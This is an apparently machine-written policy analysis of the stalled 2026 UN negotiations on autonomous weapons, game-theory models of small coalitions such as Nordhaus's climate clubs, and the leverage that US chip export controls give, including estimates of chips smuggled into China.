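Informal meetings of experts ran from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of government experts began work in 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits the means of warfare, applies to these weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2021 the parties failed to open treaty talks, and Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding.

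Much of the drafting concerned definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among a few states that insisted on covering only "lethal" systems. Most others feared that this would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a weapon identify targets as well as select and engage them, because they worried that a looser definition would cover guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues attribute such disputes to states wanting to keep particular weapons outside the rules.

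The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed that states exercise "context-appropriate human control and judgment" over the weapons. Most delegations liked the phrase but disagreed about what it meant. Austria and Pakistan argued that humanitarian law already requires such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to comply. If the United States is right, a commander might not break the law just by letting a weapon operate with little human control.

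The experts adopted their final text on 4 September 2026, after Russia and the United States insisted on changes to provisions that many states supported. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final version no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. It also referred only to humanitarian law, while earlier wording had covered all international law. The change matters for policing because humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

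### The conference of November 2026

In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The vote could not start talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties met in Geneva on 16 November.

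Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening treaty negotiations. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to a campaigner's account in OhmyNews, *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국*. The United States proposed five more years of expert meetings, ten days a year, leading to a non-binding document in 2031.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. It complained that the EU had used earlier meetings to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The talks moved behind closed doors, and the conference never formally adopted an agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*) that this had also prevented the parties from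 reviewing the rest of the convention.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the proposed mandate over the week.

| When | What the parties were considering |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, with the support of a clear majority |
| Thursday evening | The same proposal with its main provisions in dispute and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
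| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", mainly to set out how existing humanitarian law applies |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborating an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Consensus will still be required then, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol.

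The loss of "protocol" may matter more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which campaigners strongly opposed. A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding treaty, as it did after the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019, on a Russian initiative, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. But that mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate doesn't specify what kind of agreement states should write.

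Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", since states now have a mandate to work on an instrument and a binding one remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. The two views are compatible because the parties have gone further than in 2021 but have still not promised to write a treaty or to join one.

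### Who refused what

Observers disagree about how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold of Lex International, which supports a treaty, argues that the United States and Russia both got the non-committal process they wanted. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, but that the American delegation had looked for wording everyone could accept.

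An anonymous diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

These accounts are fairly consistent. The United States had openly asked for a non-binding outcome, and it could be conciliatory while Russia resisted stronger wording. The final text calls for faster work than the United States proposed but contains no stronger commitments. The public record doesn't show whether the United States would have blocked a treaty mandate if Russia had given way.

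China's position is less clear. The Guardian listed China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but both had abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Because Russia was objecting anyway, China did not have to decide whether to accept limits on its own weapons.

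Several American allies also resisted a binding treaty. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had joined 40 other parties in September 2025 in saying they were ready to negotiate, but without specifying the agreement's legal form. During the conference, France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions. South Korea favoured a non-binding text in Geneva, although it had voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2025.

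Support for a treaty is therefore weaker than the large majorities in New York suggest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that backed one during the conference. That is most of the convention's 128 parties, but far fewer than the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October.

### Why the agreements are weak

Because the CCW works by consensus, a majority could not open treaty talks, and Russia could stop willing states from using the convention to make rules for themselves. Majority voting in Geneva would still not have bound Russia or the United States to a protocol without their consent. Nor does the consensus rule explain why the General Assembly, which can decide by majority, has also produced nothing binding.

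Limited mandates are a separate problem. Governments created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to report and discuss, so these bodies could not impose duties even if every member wanted them to. The UN also keeps civilian and military AI apart, and the organisers of the Bridgetown summit left military uses off the programme. This is awkward because the same model can help a company write software and an army choose targets. But governments chose these mandates, so changing them would help only if they wanted stronger rules.

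The United States has become more opposed to international rules on AI. It voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in 2025. It also voted against that year's resolution on other military uses of AI, which passed by 167 to 5. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the change of administration and growing international tension help explain the reversal on autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation in Delhi, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

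His government nevertheless signed the voluntary Delhi statement and has promoted non-binding principles of its own. In September 2026 ministers from all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed an American draft that urges governments to avoid creating new bodies to regulate AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. American officials seem willing to join large international agreements on AI as long as these restrict regulation more than AI itself.

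The United States argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons and that nobody has established a need for new prohibitions. It also argues that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, and that a treaty binding only some states would fragment the law. The worry about fragmentation is reasonable, because a treaty without the main military powers would leave many of the most advanced weapons unregulated, but the United States is one of the powers whose absence would cause that problem.

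American reluctance also predates the current administration. In 2024 the United States told the UN that the CCW's expert group, which works by consensus, was the best place to make progress. Russia has its own reasons for refusing limits, so a US government more willing to accept them would probably not have been enough to secure a treaty mandate in November.

Rivalry between the United States and China has done less direct damage to these texts than one might expect. Each let the other's General Assembly resolution pass in 2024, and both agreed to the G20 principles two years later. In Geneva, Russia's objections mattered more than any dispute between the two. The rivalry is likely to matter more when an agreement would limit what either country can build. Chinese state media have already accused the United States of using safety as a way to control the technology.

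Some developing countries have been suspicious of AI safety for a similar reason. Dwan, who took part in the Global Digital Compact negotiations, recalled that some governments asked whether safety was a way to deny them access to the technology. They compared it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them. She now sees more agreement on the need to manage risks. A framework that helped poorer states test and use AI might win them over, but it would need funding.

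Guterres has proposed a fund for this purpose, with a first target of about three billion dollars, but the Bridgetown statement named no donors. According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cybersecurity and similar incidents, and low-income countries have six. Without more money, many states could not run the tests and file the incident reports that Guterres wants. But lack of money does not explain why nobody has agreed to binding rules, since writing a treaty costs much less than three billion dollars.

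### What the UN can still do

The UN's defenders can reasonably argue that a body without enforcement powers may still help governments agree on later rules. They cannot set a sensible limit on AI systems if they disagree about what the systems do. A panel with members from many regions may persuade governments that would distrust a report from an American company or a Chinese ministry.

The panel may also find problems that the leading developers overlook. One of its papers stresses the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A health ministry choosing software for its clinics could use that evidence without a treaty.

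Universal membership also matters to countries such as Barbados, which have little influence over how companies train the largest models but whose banks and hospitals may depend on them. At the UN, their governments can at least ask who pays when something goes wrong, whereas a small coalition would have no obligation to listen to them.

States that want binding rules can also write them without the states that refuse. In 1996 the parties to the CCW failed to agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. Canada took the effort outside the convention, and willing states had a treaty by the end of 1997. After talks stalled again in 2006, Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, and that led to a ban in 2008. Both treaties are binding and have more than 100 parties each.

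China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. For a time, the landmine ban led successive American administrations to restrict where their forces could use anti-personnel mines, but in 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine. Several European parties have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. These treaties changed what many states did, but they could not stop members from leaving once those members believed they needed the weapons.

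The same approach would suit autonomous weapons better than limits on training runs. Many states can buy or build autonomous drones, so a treaty among a hundred of them would limit arsenals even without the largest military powers. A treaty limiting training runs would mainly bind countries where such runs do not take place if the United States and China did not join.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could come from the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or from a separate conference like the one on landmines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Most states had preferred to stay with the CCW while its experts were still working. Rauf expects the choice to depend on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce anything and whether the states that want a treaty are prepared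 to leave the CCW. The chair of the expert group, In den Bosch, had called a breakaway treaty a risk, according to Al-Monitor (2026), but many campaigners now consider it the best remaining option.

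## Why might a small group agree on more than a large one?

States that leave a consensus-based forum to write their own treaty, as some did to ban landmines, escape the veto but still face free riders. But theorists of cooperation expect small groups to achieve more because bargaining is easier, each member's contribution counts for more, and members can withhold benefits from outsiders. Advocates of small coalitions often fail to distinguish these reasons, although each has different implications for how large the group should be.

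### Fewer parties at the table

The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021). In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), Kahler describes the institutions that the United States promoted after 1945 as fairly easy to enter. The International Monetary Fund and the GATT set conditions for membership, but weak and poor states could hope to meet them. An agreement on AI would also have to set conditions, and strict ones would keep states out.

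The journalist Moisés Naím (2009) proposed giving up on agreement among nearly 200 countries and instead inviting the smallest number that could have the largest effect on a given problem. He called this the "magic number". A group of eight states has only 28 pairs whose interests might clash, compared with 18,528 among 193 states.

In *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, Falkner (2016) reviews the case for small groups in climate policy. A small group has fewer interests to reconcile and needs fewer side deals, and its negotiators have less reason to posture when they meet behind closed doors. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. But Falkner argues that they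 succeeded because they avoided the hardest questions, especially who would bear the cost of cutting emissions. Negotiating in a smaller group can help states find a deal that suits them all, if there is one, but it doesn't change their interests.

There is also no agreement on how many countries the group should include. Naím suggested about 20 for climate change, which would cover at least three quarters of global emissions. Others have proposed eight, or just the United States and China. The right size depends on the group's purpose, since a global limit on emissions needs the reluctant polluters, while a group meant to set an example can leave them out.

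### When each contribution counts for more

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing enough of what its members all want. Someone who cleans a kitchen shared by four people gets a quarter of the benefit, but if a hundred people share it, they get only a hundredth and are less likely to bother. The same reasoning applies to unequal groups. Keohane notes in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that actors that are large relative to the rest have more reason both to provide a shared good and to organise others to provide it.

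In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) gives a formula for the carbon price a country will accept if it considers only its own interests. If damage is proportional to the size of the economy, that price is θγ, where θ is the country's share of the world economy and γ is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. With global damage of $25 a ton, a country with a tenth of the world economy would accept a price of $2.50. Ten such countries would each make a tenth of the effort that would be best for all of them together. Using the actual sizes of economies, Nordhaus estimates that the average would be about 12 per cent of the best level.

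Olson's argument supports minilateral coalitions less directly than it may seem, because his small groups contain everyone who benefits, while a minilateral coalition contains only some of those who do. If four states prevent dangerous training runs on their territory, the other 189 members of the UN are safer too, and they can free ride on the result however few states were invited to the talks.

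### A coalition of four among twenty states

Suppose 20 identical states can each restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 1 unit of benefit, but its restraint gives every state, itself included, 0.3 units. If all 20 restrain their developers, each ends up with a net gain of 20 × 0.3 − 1 = 5 units. But a state acting alone would lose 1 unit and gain only 0.3, so no state restrains its developers.

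Suppose the states can form one agreement. Its members restrain themselves only if this leaves them better off than if none of them did. States outside the agreement don't restrain themselves.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.7 |

Three states would lose by restraining themselves, so they would not try. Four would gain 0.2 each, and none would leave, because the other three would then stop restraining themselves and the state that left would get nothing. In a group of five, a member gets 0.5 if it stays but 1.2 if it leaves, because the other four would still restrain themselves. It would therefore rather leave, as would any member of a larger group.

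The coalition of four is therefore stable but achieves little. Each of the 16 outsiders gets 1.2, six times as much as a member, and the total gain is 20 out of a possible 100. If there were 200 states instead of 20, the stable coalition would still have four members and cover a much smaller share of the world. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used more general models and similarly found that when many countries share a resource and no third party can enforce their agreement, the agreement does little to improve on what they would have done separately.

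The example allows only one agreement. If restraint is all or nothing, five separate agreements of four states could in theory cover all 20, because every member would be indispensable to its own group. In Nordhaus's simple version, states also choose how much to do, and ten identical countries form five pairs that reach only a fifth of the best carbon price. Without penalties for outsiders, coalitions tend to be either small or shallow, which Nordhaus calls the "small coalition paradox."

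### Withholding a benefit

Suppose the members also share something worth v to each of them, such as access to chips, and deny it to outsiders. If all 20 states are members, each gets 5 + v. A state that leaves gets only 5.7. All 20 therefore stay if v is at least 0.7, which is what a state gives up by restraining itself minus the 0.3 it gains from its own effort.

If a state can replace part of the benefit after leaving, only the part it can't replace gives it a reason to stay. Suppose the benefit, v, is 1, but a state that leaves can buy something worth 0.4 elsewhere. It would lose only 0.6 of the benefit by leaving. It would get 6.1 outside and 6 inside, so it would leave.

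A large enough benefit also removes the reason for the group to stay small, since all 20 states now prefer to be members. Exclusion therefore supports starting small and letting others in, as Naím recommended, more than it supports staying small. A universal agreement could in principle withhold benefits too, but Falkner argues that a small group can do so more easily when interests differ widely, because it has fewer states to satisfy when it writes the rules.

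Exclusion is an external penalty. It takes something away from the cheater in a different relationship, such as trade, and can fall on that state alone. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state instead punishes cheating by cheating itself. Nordhaus calls this an internal penalty because it uses only the moves already in the game. Internal penalties are clumsy in a large group. If there were 20 states, 19 would have to give up their own restraint to punish one.

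Such a penalty must hurt the target enough to matter, but it need not resemble the offence. Many climate proposals would tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus points out that the United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so such a tax would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. He prefers a tariff on all exports from non-members to members.

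The penalty also has to apply to states that never join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, because otherwise a state can avoid punishment by staying out. But he warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

### What Nordhaus's climate club could achieve

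Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world economy divided into 15 regions. Members of the club agree on a minimum carbon price and impose a uniform tariff on imports from outsiders. Each region joins if it would benefit, and a club is stable only if no group of regions would gain by changing sides together. Nordhaus ran 44 versions, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

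Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, every region joined once the tariff reached about 2 per cent. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent or more secured over 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. With middling tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because most regions chose to pay the tariff. The few remaining members bought too little from outsiders for the tariff to hurt those outsiders much.

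As in Downs and colleagues' tariff example, deeper commitments needed stronger penalties. When the target carbon price is $25, a country that would have charged $2.50 on its own has to add $22.50. When both global damage and the target rise to $100, the same country would charge $10 on its own and has to add $90. Cutting emissions becomes much more expensive, but a given tariff costs an outsider no more than before.

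In one of Nordhaus's examples, all the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff on outsiders, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off. Of this $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the other members' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion, which is most of the incentive to join, comes from the tariffs the United States could then levy on outsiders.

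That reward depends on a finding in trade economics that a country can gain from a small tariff, partly because foreign sellers lower their prices, as long as nobody retaliates. Nordhaus assumes that nobody does, and his club would first need states to amend trade law to permit its tariffs and forbid retaliation. He also assumes that members don't pay each other to join. With such payments, members might never settle on how to divide the gains. Suppose three states divide a gain of 300 by majority vote. If the plan is to give each state 100, two of them can vote instead to take 110 each and leave the third 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal. A coalition that shared out scarce chips among its members could have the same problem.

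Nordhaus presents the model as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. It shows that, under its assumptions, a club can hold together once someone has designed it. He gives no clear answer on who would start it.

### What changes when the subject is AI

The 20 states in the coalition example are identical, so any four would work equally well. An AI agreement among four states would constrain few of the largest training runs if it left out the United States and China. Because compute is unevenly distributed, an agreement among very few states could cover most of the activity it was meant to limit. However, a state the group cannot do without can insist on weak rules.

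The states that matter most may also be the hardest to recruit. The regions in Nordhaus's model differ in size and in how much carbon their economies use. Canada joined in 88 per cent of the versions with a tariff, while South Africa, where cutting emissions would be especially costly relative to the size of its economy, joined in 45 per cent. Limits on AI would probably cost most in the countries with the largest AI industries, which are the countries the limits would need to cover.

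Members of Nordhaus's club profit from their tariffs, but a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. In the example, each remaining member loses 0.3 when a state leaves. If withholding chips brought the state back, the members would benefit as long as each lost less than 0.3 by doing so. If it stayed away, they would lose the sales and gain nothing, except perhaps by deterring others from leaving. The cost would also fall mainly on the few countries that make the chips, while every member would benefit. Each chip-making country would have an incentive to let the others withhold chips, so the free-rider problem could reappear inside the coalition.

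The example also assumes that every act of restraint helps a little, even if other states do nothing. That may be roughly right if the danger grows with the number of models that can help criminals break into computers. It would be wrong if a single project could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the 20 states get their full benefit only if all of them restrain themselves, and nothing otherwise. Each member of a coalition of 19 would then lose 1 and gain nothing. But a coalition of 20 would hold together even without chips to withhold, because any state that left would lose its payoff of 5.

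That coalition would last only while every government believed that its own project would endanger it too, rather than give it a lasting lead. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model and acknowledged that they raise different design problems. For AI, a small coalition facing such a threshold would have to include every state capable of carrying out the dangerous project, or be able to stop those that stayed outside. That would be easier while few states had the necessary chips, and harder as more acquired them.

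Withholding chips has one advantage over imposing tariffs, however. Climate clubs penalize polluters through trade because they cannot exclude polluters from the benefits of a stable climate. An AI coalition could withhold the equipment that the dangerous activity requires, which would make that activity harder even for a state that accepted the penalty rather than change course.

### Would reluctant powers join?

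Falkner doubts that small climate groups can win over large polluters that do not already want to act. GATT's founding members expected fairly quick gains from lower tariffs, whereas climate talks mostly divide up costs. A group that includes all the main polluters still has to deal with their disagreements. Without the reluctant ones, its members can agree on more but control a smaller share of emissions.

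Benefits for members may not solve this. States would pursue profitable cooperation on clean technology anyway, and that cooperation might do little to cut emissions. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, which included the United States and focused on energy efficiency, closed after five years with little discernible effect on emissions. It also did not set up a comprehensive system for checking what members did. Falkner expects outsiders to respond to a penalty such as a tariff by fighting it rather than joining the club. When the European Union announced that international airlines would have to join its carbon market, the United States, China and India challenged the plan.

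In *Climate clubs*, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021) distinguish groups that promote a shared goal, groups that bargain, and groups that use benefits and penalties to change what states want to do. They consider the last kind the hardest to create, because major powers tend to reject binding rules with sanctions. They think Nordhaus's model explains how a club would work once it existed, but not how states would agree to set one up. The idea was also little known outside academia, since 17 of the 24 diplomats, officials and researchers they interviewed were unfamiliar with it.

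Supporters of clubs reply that the alternative is worse. Nordhaus argued again after the Paris Agreement, in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), that voluntary arrangements encourage free riding. Global Solutions Initiative's *Creating an Effective Legally Binding and Enforcement Climate Club* (2025) likewise points to three decades of UN talks without adequate binding targets or penalties. But the failure of voluntary agreements does not show that states would accept a club with sanctions. Governments may reject both because they do not want to pay for deep emissions cuts.

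Nordhaus's better reply is that every region in his model, including those that stay out, prefers a club with a modest carbon price and a low tariff to no club, because outsiders gain more from the members' emissions cuts than they lose from the tariff. If that is right, outsiders have less reason to resist a club than Falkner expects, although they might still challenge the tariff in the hope of getting the cuts without paying it. An AI coalition could make a similar case to outsiders if its rules made them safer and it withheld only the most advanced chips. That case would be less persuasive to a government that wanted those chips to catch up.

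Falkner thinks small groups are useful when their members already want similar things, and that talks between great powers can help wider negotiations. He cites the emissions agreement that the United States and China announced in November 2014 after nine months of bilateral talks. Observers widely credited it with improving the prospects for the Paris climate agreement a year later. The deal did not depend on either country being able to exclude the other.

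For AI, his doubts apply most strongly to the United States and China, which would have to limit their own companies and could retaliate against a penalty. They apply less to a country that wants to buy advanced chips and has no plans for the largest training runs. Such a country would give up little by joining, so a fairly small benefit might persuade it, but its promise would also do little to reduce the danger.

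## How much leverage do chips and compute give, and how long will it last?

A coalition that withholds chips has little leverage over a state that can buy them elsewhere, make its own or manage with fewer. Most countries currently have no good alternative to the coalition's chips. China is less dependent because it makes some of its own, and it can also withhold materials that foreign chipmakers need.

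### Which states can refuse

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s. Analysts use the H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, as a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Total compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker run by the research organisation Epoch AI, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025, but that figure measured the performance of large clusters, so the lower figure does not mean China's share fell.

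| Step | Main suppliers | Who can refuse | How soon a substitute could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60 per cent of AI compute | United States | Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030 |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens | United States | Probably years, for the most advanced chips |
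| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Netherlands | Probably the slowest step to replace |
| Fabrication | TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip | Taiwan, and the United States through its rules on foreign goods | Chinese factories already make AI chips, but far fewer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | South Korea and the United States | Chinese production will grow, but not enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030 |
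| Materials | China, for gallium and graphite | China | Slowly for gallium, sooner for antimony, most of which other countries mine |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own 71 per cent of AI compute | United States | As soon as someone else can get the chips and the power |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Without enough HBM, a fast processor is idle much of the time. Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. South Korea, a major HBM producer, therefore has more influence than its small role in training the largest models would suggest.

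Several of these states need each other's help. An American refusal to sell chipmaking equipment would achieve much less if Dutch or Japanese companies filled the orders. The United States tightened its equipment controls in October 2023, apparently to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

A cut-off also takes time to have an effect, because the chips a country already has keep working. Suppose a state holds 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and can add no more. If the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the state's share will fall to 1.5 per cent after one year and to less than half a per cent after two. This decline would matter a great deal to a government that wants to keep up with the leaders, but much less to one that already has the chips it needs.

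### How a cut-off works in law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides on American export licences and can attach conditions to them. Before November 2026, companies needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. They also needed one to ship to any other country if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

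Most of the chips come from Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. If TSMC uses American tools to make an advanced chip, selling it to a Chinese company can require a US licence even though the chip has never been in the United States. US controls still apply to the chip after another foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

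In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two more rules on foreign-made products and extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Foreign companies have a strong reason to obey because BIS can put them on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to provide them with controlled American goods.

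Neither kind of rule stops a Chinese company from renting computing time in, say, Malaysia, because the chips never enter China and their owner may not be Chinese. But under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

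A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would complete about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of what a 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs.

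A Chinese company might try to rent smaller amounts of compute from several data centres. The rule counts centres together if they share work over a network. Centres that do not share work would be poorly suited to a single large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A company that only wanted to run finished models could split the work more easily.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after buying its chips needs permission. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". But without controls built into the hardware, the United States cannot switch off chips in another country and can only refuse to send more. An operator that does not need more chips therefore has less reason to comply.

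### Four years of changing policy

The United States has changed these controls almost every year since it introduced them in October 2022. The first version relied partly on how fast chips could exchange data with each other, which designers could reduce without making the chips much weaker. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from going through intermediaries.

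In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It put 18 countries in a top tier and limited how much compute most others could buy. It also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. Like a club, the rule gave trusted partners better terms, but one state had designed it and the partners had not agreed to it. After the partners and industry protested, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

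The new administration made separate deals instead. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, describes one with the United Arab Emirates that would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The two governments announced the deal before settling the details, including the security measures.

Policy towards China then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is more powerful than the H100 but is now two generations behind Nvidia's best. Under a rule issued in January 2026, BIS reviewed applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on sales to China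 at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* on licensing data that a US House committee published in November 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved nearly 880,000. Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Tencent got permission for all 150,000 it wanted, although the Pentagon had listed it as a company linked to China's military.

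China did not take all the chips it was allowed. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland. It wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the three months to late October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. If a coalition offered China access to such chips in return for accepting limits, Beijing might see little value in the offer.

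The November 2026 rule tightened policy again. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule affects the United Arab Emirates and chip designers in Israel, so it also burdens friendly states.

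When BIS considers a licence for one of those five countries, it will look at how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or harsher licensing, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). This is closer to the conditional access that a coalition would need, because a country's supply of chips now depends partly on what its government does. But the condition concerns keeping chips from China, and doesn't require any of these governments to assess the safety of a model or limit a training run.

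### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. The range is too wide to say with much confidence whether smuggling is a modest addition to China's supply or one of its main sources.

Trade records give a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit. The gap also excludes any shipments that smugglers keep out of both countries' records.

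The median estimate of smuggled chips is only about 4 per cent of the world's AI compute, so smuggling has not threatened the American lead. Smuggling matters much more for an agreement that forbids training runs above a fixed size. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 29,000 H100s, a tenth of the lowest estimate, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days. The chips would have to be in one place or a few well-connected ones, and smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers. But a government that wanted to gather 29,000 of them would not need to acquire any more.

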